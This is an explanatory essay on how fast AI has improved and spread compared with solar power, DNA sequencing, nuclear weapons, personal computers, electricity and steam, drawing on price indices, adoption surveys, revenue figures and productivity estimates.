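Modest yearly improvements made solar modules far cheaper over several decades. Farmer and Lafond estimate that a watt of capacity cost about $1,910 in 1956 and $0.82 in 2013, both in 2013 dollars. The price fell 2,330-fold over those 57 years, but a dollar bought only 15% more capacity each year on average. At 13-fold a year, AI would match the total improvement in about three years.

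### Peak years and long runs

In the three years from October 2007, the cost of sequencing a genome fell 6.3-fold a year, about half as fast as AI has improved by Epoch AI's estimate of 13-fold a year. Sequencing improved 21-fold in its best year, but comparing that with the AI figure isn't fair, because the AI figure is an average over three years or more.

The estimate from Gundlach and colleagues, 5- to 10-fold a year over 19 months, gives a different result. Sequencing got cheaper faster than that, by 13-fold a year, in the 18 months from October 2007. Part of that fall reflects when the institute's sequencing centres adopted new machines, which had already been on sale for a couple of years. A record based on the cheapest available method would probably show a slower fall that started earlier.

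Periods of fast improvement also end. From January 2012 to 2022, the cost of sequencing a genome fell only 1.3-fold a year, slightly slower than Moore's law. The capacity of commercial optical fibre systems roughly doubled every year in the late 1990s, after engineers learned to send many colours of light down one fibre, but later grew by about 20% a year. Grace (2017) found that even the price of computing had recently been falling substantially more slowly than before.

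If the price of AI ability fell 13-fold a year for three years and then only at the pace of Moore's law for seventeen, its average fall over the twenty years would be 2.0-fold a year, only slightly faster than the 1.8-fold for DNA sequencing. The total fall since 2023 is also fairly small by historical standards. At 13-fold a year, the price of AI ability would take almost five years to match the 180,000-fold fall in the cost of a genome, and about eleven to match the smaller of Nordhaus's figures for computing.

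Some older software may also have improved faster than hardware for a long time. Between 1991 and 2007, better methods roughly doubled the speed of some mixed integer programming software every year. Computers also got faster, so the time needed to solve some problems probably fell almost threefold a year over that period. The record of AI prices is too short to show whether they can keep falling for that long.

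### The choice of unit

Farmer and Lafond call the lack of stable units a ubiquitous problem in this kind of research. A kilowatt-hour is the same product in any decade, but a television from 1990 is a different product from one made in 1960. Even stable units can leave out much of what people pay for. A solar module is only part of a working installation, and the other parts have not become cheaper as quickly.

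Unlike a genome, which is a fairly stable unit, a token is a poor unit for tracking prices, because tokens from a better model are worth more. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (Du, 2026) reports that token prices fell roughly 600-fold between 2020 and 2026, or 2.9-fold a year. But prices halved every 1.1 years for the cheapest class of models and every 1.55 years for the middle class, and showed no clear trend for flagship models, so whether AI is beating Moore's law on this measure depends on the class of model.

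A benchmark score is better, but developers can train small models for a particular test, and the price of a given score then falls faster than the price of the ability it is meant to measure. Zhu checked for this by removing six benchmarks that showed signs of leaked questions. The models' ranking hardly changed, but the gaps between them did. With one way of handling errors in the ability scores, the yearly gain dropped from 2.4-fold to 1.5-fold.

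The measured fall in AI prices also depends on which prices are averaged and how they are weighted. According to the spending platform Ramp, the price American businesses paid per million tokens fell from $1.15 in March 2026 to 68 cents by September (Fortune, 2026), but Zhu's index of list prices did not fall between January and July of that year. Both results can be right, because Ramp's figure isn't adjusted for quality and businesses were moving to less advanced models. Weighting models by use can also make the fall look faster. For 56 models on one marketplace in 2025, Zhu's adjusted price fell about 7-fold when all models were weighted equally and more than 20-fold when they were weighted by use.

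Gundlach and colleagues find that the cost of running frontier models on benchmarks meanwhile rose 3- to 18-fold a year, because the models were larger and wrote out more reasoning. About half of the measured progress on the science questions was associated with higher spending per run.

This is less bad for users than it sounds, because the newer models also do longer tasks. Redwood Research calculates that frontier models cost roughly 3% as much as a person on tasks they succeed at half the time, and that this share has not risen as the tasks have got longer. In a reply to Toby Ord, Epoch AI adds that the cost of any given level of ability still falls rapidly after a model first reaches it.

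### From first demonstration to major result

Another way to compare speed is to count the years between a technology's first convincing demonstration and a result that almost everyone considers important.

| Technology | First demonstration | Major result | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear fission | Hahn and Strassmann's experiment, December 1938 | first atomic bomb test, July 1945 | 6½ years |
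| Spaceflight | Sputnik, October 1957 | Moon landing, July 1969 | 12 years |
| Powered flight | the Wright brothers, December 1903 | first non-stop Atlantic flight, June 1919 | 15½ years |
| Deep learning | AlexNet, September 2012 | proof of the Riemann hypothesis, November 2026 | 14 years |
| Transformer | first paper, June 2017 | the same proof | 9½ years |

By this measure AI has progressed quickly, but nuclear technology progressed faster. In December 1938 Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann in Berlin found barium in uranium they had bombarded with neutrons, and Lise Meitner and Otto Frisch soon explained that the nucleus had split. Within four years Enrico Fermi's team in Chicago produced a controlled chain reaction. Less than three years after that, the United States had built factories that made enough uranium-235 and plutonium for bombs, and had used the bombs to destroy Hiroshima and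 Nagasaki.

The starting and finishing dates are both debatable. German rockets had reached space by 1944, which would add 13 years to the second row, and the neural network dates from the 1950s. If AlphaGo's victory in 2016 counts as the major result of deep learning, then deep learning took three and a half years to reach it.

The atomic bomb and the Moon landing also came from crash programmes, in which a government spends heavily on one goal and accepts a lot of waste to save time. The Manhattan Project built plants for several ways of making bomb material at once, because nobody knew which would work. It cost about $2 billion, or roughly $35 billion today, and employed around 125,000 people at its peak. Apollo cost about $25 billion, or roughly $300 billion today, and involved about 400,000 people.

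AI now has more funding than either. Four large companies planned to spend $725 billion on buildings and equipment in 2026, more than twice the cost of the Apollo programme, though not all of that is for AI. However, the companies compete with one another and have to earn the money back, while Apollo's engineers only had to land a crew on the Moon and bring it home.

The crash programmes were so fast partly because each had a single goal, which is also why their pace did not last. The last Apollo crew left the Moon in December 1972, three and a half years after the first one landed. Progress in AI has so far continued after each well-known result, and its methods have spread to unrelated tasks, a difference that is lost when fields are compared only by the years they took to reach one achievement.

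### Have there been bigger jumps?

AI Impacts looked for discontinuities, or sudden jumps ahead of the trend, in 38 histories of technological progress. By 2020 it had found ten events that each amounted to more than a hundred years of progress at the earlier rate.

The largest jump in performance came with the atomic bomb. The energy released per kilogram of explosive had barely changed for centuries, but the first nuclear weapons released thousands of times more per kilogram than TNT, equivalent to about 7,000 years of progress at the previous rate. It isn't clear that they were better value for money at first.

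The Atlantic telegraph cable of 1858 cut the time needed to send a message across the ocean from over a week to less than a day. It failed after a few weeks, and a lasting cable followed in 1866. Superconductors, which carry electricity without resistance, also improved suddenly. The highest temperature at which any known material was superconducting rose only from 4 to 23 kelvin between 1911 and 1973. It then reached about 35 kelvin in 1986 and, with a new ceramic, about 93 kelvin in 1987.

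Several older technologies made far larger jumps ahead of their earlier trends than any in AI's long-term records. AI Impacts put AlexNet three years ahead of the earlier trend in image recognition, and the chess program Rybka 3 about four years ahead of the trend in its field.

But the measure favours technologies that were improving slowly. If a record has been rising by 1% a year, something 2.7 times as good is a hundred-year jump. METR's time horizon has doubled about every seven months since 2019. A hundred years at that pace is 171 doublings, so no model could produce a hundred-year jump. A technology can advance fast through many moderate improvements in quick succession, and the measure would not show anything unusual.

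AI Impacts also chose many of its cases because someone had suggested they contained a jump, so its ten events don't show how often jumps happen. But they are evidence that a sudden advance far beyond the previous trend would not be unique to AI.

### Progress per researcher

Rates of improvement also ignore how much work each improvement took. Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), used a simple relation:

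rate of progress = research productivity × number of researchers

"Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" estimates the effective number of researchers by dividing research spending by the wage of a highly skilled worker, so money spent on equipment counts too. Moore's law held steady for decades, but by 2014 it took more than 18 times as many researchers to double the number of transistors on a chip as in the early 1970s. Research productivity in chips had fallen by about 6.8% a year, halving roughly every ten years. The paper also found declines in farming and medicine. For the American economy as a whole, research effort rose 23-fold from the 1930s while the productivity of that research fell 41-fold.

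This calculation can be done roughly for AI. Ho and colleagues fitted a constant rate of improvement, with better methods cutting the compute needed to train a language model 2.7-fold a year from 2012 to 2023. If the number of researchers grew as fast as AI publications, which doubled about every eight years, research productivity fell by about 8% a year. If it instead grew as fast as submissions to the NeurIPS conference, which doubled every three and a half years, productivity fell by about 18% a year.

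Neither count is good, because most papers are not about making training cheaper, and counting papers leaves out the cost of computing for experiments. That cost grew so fast that including it would probably make the decline steeper. So before 2024, AI seems to have fit the pattern that Bloom and colleagues found. Researchers kept up a very fast pace by putting in more and more effort. Chip makers had done the same for fifty years, though at a slower pace.

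The change of pace in 2024 may have interrupted the decline. Epoch AI's index started to rise almost twice as fast, and the number of researchers probably didn't double that quickly. But OpenAI's projected spending on research computing almost doubled between 2024 and 2025. If we measure effort by spending, as Bloom and colleagues did, it grew about as much as the pace of progress.

AI agents that do research make research productivity harder to measure. Money spent on running them counts as research effort, as salaries do, but it can buy far more experiments than the same money spent on staff. METR estimates that agents make Anthropic's progress 1.7 times as fast. If that is right, the company's research productivity could be rising for the first time in years, as long as the cost of running the agents and their experiments grows more slowly than the progress they bring.

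## Has AI spread faster than earlier technologies?

Generative AI, meaning systems that produce text, pictures or code on request, has spread among American adults faster than personal computers or the internet did. It has spread more slowly among firms, and workers use it for only a small part of their time. It has been on the mass market for only four years, while steam, electricity and computers took from about fourteen years to a century to have their largest effects on output.

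### Where the 53% figure comes from

The *AI Index Report 2026*, from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), contains the best-known version of the claim that AI has spread faster than earlier technologies. It reports that generative AI reached 53% of the population within three years, faster than the personal computer or the internet. According to a footnote to the chart, the figure covers only Americans aged 18 to 64, but the company blog SmarterX (2026) repeated it as 53% of the global population.

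The mistake is easy to make because the report's next sentence compares countries and ranks the United States 24th in the world, with 28.3% of people using AI. That figure comes from Microsoft, which measures use differently. By Microsoft's count for late 2025, 64% of people in the United Arab Emirates and 61% in Singapore used AI, and no other country reached 50%.

The 53% comes from surveys by the economists Bick, Blandin and Deming (2024), in *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI*. They ask people with jobs whether they use generative AI for their job and whether they use it outside it, and ask everyone else whether they use it. Anyone who says yes counts as a user. The economists copied the wording from a question the Census Bureau began asking about computers in 1984, so that the answers can be compared.

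Each of the two main rounds in 2024 had about 5,000 respondents from a commercial online panel. Bick and colleagues weight the answers to match official statistics on characteristics such as age, education and occupation. People who answer surveys online may also be more willing to try a chatbot, and weighting can't fully correct for that. But the results agree with other surveys of ChatGPT use, including some that people without internet access could answer.

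*Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate Overall*, a data series that Bick, Blandin and Deming keep up to date, shows use rising from 44.6% in the summer of 2024 to 61.8% in the spring of 2026. Stanford's 53% is the average of the four rounds in 2025. The first version of their paper gave 39.4% for August 2024, about five points lower than the current figure for the same survey. That revision is as large as half a year's growth, so small differences between technologies shouldn't carry much weight.

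### Generative AI, computers and the internet at the same age

Bick and colleagues compare technologies by measuring time from when each one's first mass-market product appeared. The St. Louis Fed's *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI* (2024) summarizes their results and gives these figures.

| Technology | Clock starts | Early adoption | Time to reach about 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generative AI | ChatGPT, November 2022 | 39% after two years | 2 years |
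| Internet | opened to commercial traffic, April 1995 | 20% after two years | 5 years |
| Personal computer | IBM PC, August 1981 | 20% after three years | 12 years |

Generative AI has reached 62% adoption after three and a half years, while computers took twenty years to reach 66%. Electricity spread even more slowly. *Survey of Product Impact in the Connected Economy* (2025), by the technology industry lobby CCIA, notes that only 10% of American households had a connection about three decades after New York's first power station opened in 1882.

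AI's lead is much smaller at work. In 1984, three years after the IBM PC came out, 25% of workers used a computer for their job. In 2024, two years after ChatGPT came out, about 27% used generative AI for theirs. The 2025 version of *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI* therefore concluded that AI had spread at work as fast as the personal computer. The 2026 journal version, which has higher estimates of AI use, concludes that AI has spread faster.

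The comparison probably slightly overstates how quickly the personal computer spread. The 1984 question was about any computer, so the 25% presumably includes clerks using terminals connected to large machines their employers had bought before 1981.

### Free trials and the starting date

An IBM PC cost at least $1,565 in 1981, more than $5,000 in today's money. To use the internet in 1995, a household needed a computer, a modem and a subscription. ChatGPT has a free version and runs on phones that people already own. Bick and colleagues suggest that these differences in cost and ease of use explain why AI spread faster outside work.

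Any free online service has this advantage. In July 2023 Meta's social network Threads signed up 100 million people in five days, because Instagram users could join with their existing accounts. Threads is still a less important invention than electricity. AI has spread fast, partly because it costs little to try, but that speed is weak evidence of how much the technology matters.

The choice of starting date is a smaller problem than it seems. AI research began in the 1950s, and companies were selling AI products long before ChatGPT. Bick and colleagues cite a finding that fewer than 6% of American firms had used machine learning or similar methods by 2017, five years after AlexNet. If we measured from 2012, AI's spread would look slow.

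However, counting from a late start date makes the other technologies look faster too. Researchers had used the internet's predecessor since 1969, and hobbyists could buy ready-made home computers in 1977. If we count from June 2020, when OpenAI first offered outside developers access to GPT-3, AI took about four years to reach 40%. That is still slightly less than the internet's five years.

### What counts as use

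A bigger weakness is that someone who asks a chatbot for a recipe once a month counts as a user, just like a programmer who uses one all day. Among people who used generative AI for work in 2024, 34% had used it every working day of the previous week and 14% had not used it that week. On the days they used it, about a fifth spent less than 15 minutes and about a third spent an hour or more.

Use has deepened since then, but not by much. The FRED Blog's *Does generative AI save time at work?* reports that 39.2% of employed adults used generative AI for work in a given week in the spring of 2026, up from 28.2% in the summer of 2024. The share of all working hours spent using it rose from 4.1% to 6.3% over roughly the same period.

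Other surveys give quite different numbers. Stockton's *Half of all US employees now use artificial intelligence at work* reports a Gallup poll from early 2026 in which 28% of employees used AI daily or weekly. SSRS's *AI Usage in America* (2026) found in May that 65% of American adults had used an AI platform in the past week. That is higher than the share who said they used generative AI at all in the survey by Bick and colleagues.

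Equitable Growth's *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (2026) describes the most detailed evidence, a survey of nearly 14,000 workers about the tasks in their jobs. In more than 80% of occupations, at least one worker in five uses AI. The share ranges from 5% of animal caretakers to 87% of computer research scientists. But fewer than 3% of tasks are done with AI by more than half of the people who perform them. Even in the occupations where AI use is most common, workers use it for different parts of the job, so there is seldom one task for which everyone uses it.

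### Why fewer firms than workers use AI

The Census Bureau has asked American firms about AI every two weeks since September 2023. At first it asked whether a firm used AI in "producing goods or services". In November 2025 it broadened the question to cover any business function, such as marketing or accounting (Federal Reserve, 2026).

The reported share of American firms using AI rose from about 10% shortly before the survey question was reworded to about 18% at the end of 2025. The new wording probably caused most of that jump, since few firms are likely to have started using AI in those few weeks. The St. Louis Fed's *Measuring AI Adoption among Firms* (2026) confirms that the new question raised the rate. It adds that the older, narrower question had made American firms appear to be behind European ones in adopting AI, although surveys of workers show the opposite.

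On the new question, adoption then rose from 18% to 22% in eight months, according to *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, 2026). At that rate, 6 points a year, half of American firms would be using AI in the spring of 2031, eight and a half years after ChatGPT's release. New technologies often spread faster midway through their adoption than at the beginning, so AI may reach half of firms sooner.

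TechInformed reports the 18% alongside two other figures from late 2025. About 41% of workers used generative AI for their jobs, and 78% of the labour force worked at firms that had adopted AI. All three can be true because most firms are small. Suppose one firm has 910 employees and nine others have 10 each. If only the large firm uses AI, 10% of firms use it, but 91% of employees work at that firm.

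Some workers also use AI even though their employer has not adopted it. In August 2024, 27% of workers said their employer encouraged them to use generative AI. Of those, 83% used it, compared with 7% of workers who reported no encouragement. Encouragement may well increase use, but firms are also more likely to encourage workers to use AI where it is already useful.

### Arrival and depth across countries

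In *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion*, Comin and Hobijn (2008) studied 15 technologies in 166 countries over two centuries. They estimated the adoption lag, the time between a technology's invention and its adoption in a given country, and found an average of 47 years. *How do new technologies diffuse*, a later study with newer technologies, covers 31 technologies in 139 countries and gives a lag of 41 years.

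Both that study and *Technology Diffusion* (Stokey, 2018) point out that the lags have become shorter over time. Estimates for single technologies range from over a century for steamships to under ten years for the internet. Generative AI continues this trend. People in most countries could use ChatGPT within months of its release, and even counting from the Transformer paper of 2017, the lag was only five or six years.

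But early arrival has not led to equal use. *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why has Income Diverged?* (Comin and Mestieri, 2013) found that poor countries have been catching up with rich ones in how soon they get new technologies, while falling further behind in how widely they use them. AI seems to be following the same pattern. Stanford HAI reports that between 25% and 45% of people use AI in most rich economies, and that use is lower in South Asia and sub-Saharan Africa. Countries don't have to build anything like a railway before people can use chatbots, but people do need a phone, an internet connection, and some work or study that a chatbot can help with.

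### Users and revenue

OpenAI occasionally publishes ChatGPT's weekly user count. Revenue figures come from company statements and press reports. All the figures below are unaudited.

| Date | ChatGPT weekly users | OpenAI annualised revenue | Anthropic annualised revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2023 | 100 million | $2 billion | $0.1 billion |
| Late 2024 | 300 million | $6 billion | $1 billion |
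| Late 2025 | 800 million | over $20 billion | $9 billion |
| Early 2026 | 900 million | $25 billion | $19 billion |
| July and August 2026 | | over $40 billion | over $65 billion |

The early 2026 revenue figures are from Stanford HAI, which took them from Epoch AI's data and warns that they are only a rough guide. The last row is the least certain. The $40 billion comes from the Business Times article *ChatGPT maker OpenAI's revenue run rate tops US$40 billion ahead of IPO* (2026), and the $65 billion from a Reuters report that cites a single unnamed source. At the end of September, Axios put OpenAI's figure near $70 billion, also citing unnamed sources. That would be a rise of up to 75% in less than seven weeks, so the figure needs confirmation.

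Annualised revenue is usually the latest month's revenue multiplied by twelve, which overstates what a fast-growing company has earned over the past year. If revenue grows by 10% a month, the past twelve months bring in 7.5 times the latest month's revenue, so the annualised figure is 60% higher than the year's actual revenue.

Even so, very few companies have grown this fast. Google's revenue rose from $1.5 billion in 2003 to $21.8 billion in 2008. OpenAI's revenue covered a similar range in about two years, though on the annualised measure, which gives higher figures. Stanford HAI finds that OpenAI's early revenue also grew faster than Uber's or Moderna's.

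ChatGPT's user growth has slowed while revenue growth has sped up. Its weekly users doubled about every eight months from late 2023 to late 2025, but then took almost five months to grow from 800 million to 900 million, a pace at which doubling would take over two years. The extra revenue must therefore have come mostly from heavier use and from businesses, rather than from new people trying a chatbot.

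### AI as a normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that improvements in AI and changes in the economy happen at different speeds. Researchers first invent a method, then companies build products with it, people start using the products, and finally organisations, laws and habits change to make good use of them. GPT-3, a language model, appeared in 2020, ChatGPT followed in 2022, and by spring 2026 people were using generative AI in 6.3% of their working hours.

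Narayanan and Kapoor think the later stages will take decades because they depend on how fast people and institutions can change. In risky work, such as driving or medicine, developers can learn how a product fails only by using it in real conditions, and they must do so slowly enough to be safe. Narayanan and Kapoor call AI a "normal" technology, but they use the term for important technologies too, including electricity.

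They also dispute that AI has spread unusually fast. The headline adoption rate of 40% in 2024 corresponded to only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours, according to an estimate published at the time. They write that AI may even have spread more slowly than the personal computer if one accounts for hours of use and the price of a computer.

We can't check this directly, because the 1984 survey did not record how long people spent at their computers. But if the 25% of workers who used computers in 1984 spent a quarter of their working time on them, computers were in use for about 6% of all working hours. Generative AI reached the same share in 2026, a few months later in its life. A quarter of the day seems low for anyone who typed or entered data for a living, so Narayanan and Kapoor could easily be right about hours of use at work.

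Revenue is the best evidence on the other side. A survey can count an employee who tried a chatbot once as a user, but firms don't pay billions of dollars for tools they hardly use. Revenue has also grown while the price of a given level of ability has fallen, so the amount of work customers buy has probably grown faster than their spending.

Agents are another reason to expect faster change. Firms had to rebuild their factories to get the most out of electric motors, whereas an agent can use the software and documents an office already has. If it can do a whole job, the firm may not need to reorganise much. In *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025), a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, Scott Alexander and colleagues at the AI Futures Project add that professionals often start using AI without waiting for their institutions to approve it.

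The data on agents partly support each side. In nearly every business function, fewer than one in ten organisations had scaled up agents in 2025, according to a McKinsey survey reproduced by Stanford HAI. A year later, 40% of firms with revenue above $1 billion were scaling them somewhere in the business, up from 27%, according to McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* (2026). But the share of firms that saw any effect on operating profit stayed at 37%.

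The revenue is also still small compared with the world economy. Even by the highest reports, OpenAI and Anthropic together take in about $135 billion a year, or a little over 0.1% of world output. Both sides can accept that number, but they disagree about whether growth will continue near its present rate once firms have found the easy uses, and four years of data are too few to tell.

### How long steam, electricity and computers took

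In *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990), the economic historian Paul David explained why electricity raised productivity so little at first. A steam-powered factory had one large engine, which turned long shafts under the ceilings, and belts carried the power down to each machine. When owners first bought electric motors, many replaced the engine with a single motor and kept the shafts.

The larger gains came when each machine got its own small motor. Managers could then arrange machines in the order of the work instead of around the shafts, put the factory on one floor, and switch off machines nobody was using. These changes usually required a new building, and few owners would tear down a factory that still worked. In 1899 electric motors supplied less than 5% of the power for factory machinery, and they reached half about two decades later. Productivity in American manufacturing surged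 in the 1920s, and David attributed roughly half of the acceleration to the spread of these motors.

Steam took even longer. In *Steam as a General Purpose Technology* (2004), Nicholas Crafts estimated that steam added about 0.01 to 0.02 percentage points to the yearly growth of British output per worker until 1830. Its contribution peaked at about 0.4 points between 1850 and 1870, after engineers had developed efficient high-pressure engines.

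| Technology | Start | Largest effect on productivity | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steam | Watt's patent, 1769 | 1850 to 1870 | 80 to 100 years |
| Electricity | first public power stations, 1882 | 1920s | about 40 years |
| Personal computer | IBM PC, 1981 | 1995 to about 2004 | 14 years or more |

The delays have become shorter, but three cases are too few to establish a general rule, and the starting dates are again debatable. If we count from the first commercial computers of the early 1950s, the computer's delay was over forty years, no shorter than electricity's.

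### Effects on output so far

Stanford HAI calls the evidence on AI's effect on the whole economy early and mixed. The closest thing to an estimate comes from asking workers how much longer their work would have taken without AI. Their answers add up to time savings of 1.4% of all working hours in late 2024 and 2.2% in spring 2026, according to *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Time Savings* by Bick, Blandin and Deming.

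Bick and colleagues calculated that the earlier saving could raise productivity by 1.1%. If the same ratio still holds, the increase since then is worth about 0.6 points in eighteen months:

(2.2% − 1.4%) × (1.1 / 1.4) ≈ 0.6%

That is 0.4 percentage points a year. If this figure is right, generative AI had about as large a yearly effect in its fourth year as steam had at its peak, after eighty years.

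This estimate is doubtful, partly because people are poor judges of the time they save. In METR's 2025 trial, programmers took 19% longer with AI but believed it had made them about 20% faster. Workers who do save time may also go home early or spend it on something of little value, so the estimate is closer to what AI could add than to what it has added.

Official output figures also leave out much of what people get from free products. Stanford HAI describes a study that asked American users how much they would want to be paid to give up generative AI for a month. The average answer in early 2026 was $125, which comes to $172 billion a year for all users. But the median was only $11.40, so a minority who value AI highly account for most of that total.

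### More code, but few extra programs

AI should show its effects first in software, because programmers adopted it early and can measure what they write. Stanford HAI reports that controlled studies have found gains of about 26% in software development, compared with about 15% in customer support.

Mert Demirer, Leon Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180%, according to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026). Software releases rose by only 30%, and downloads did not rise to match.

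The gap between code and releases is about what one would expect if programmers spend most of their time on other things. Suppose that writing code takes 36% of the work behind a release, and that people spend the rest on deciding what to build, reviewing and testing. If AI makes the writing 2.8 times as fast and changes nothing else, the time for each release falls to

0.64 + 0.36 / 2.8 ≈ 0.77

of what it was, and programmers can finish 30% more releases. For a much larger gain, AI would have to speed up the reviewing, testing and deciding as well, which is what companies now hope agents will do.

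Faster programming can do little to increase downloads, because people have limited time for new software and a developer who can build an app in a weekend may build one that few people want.
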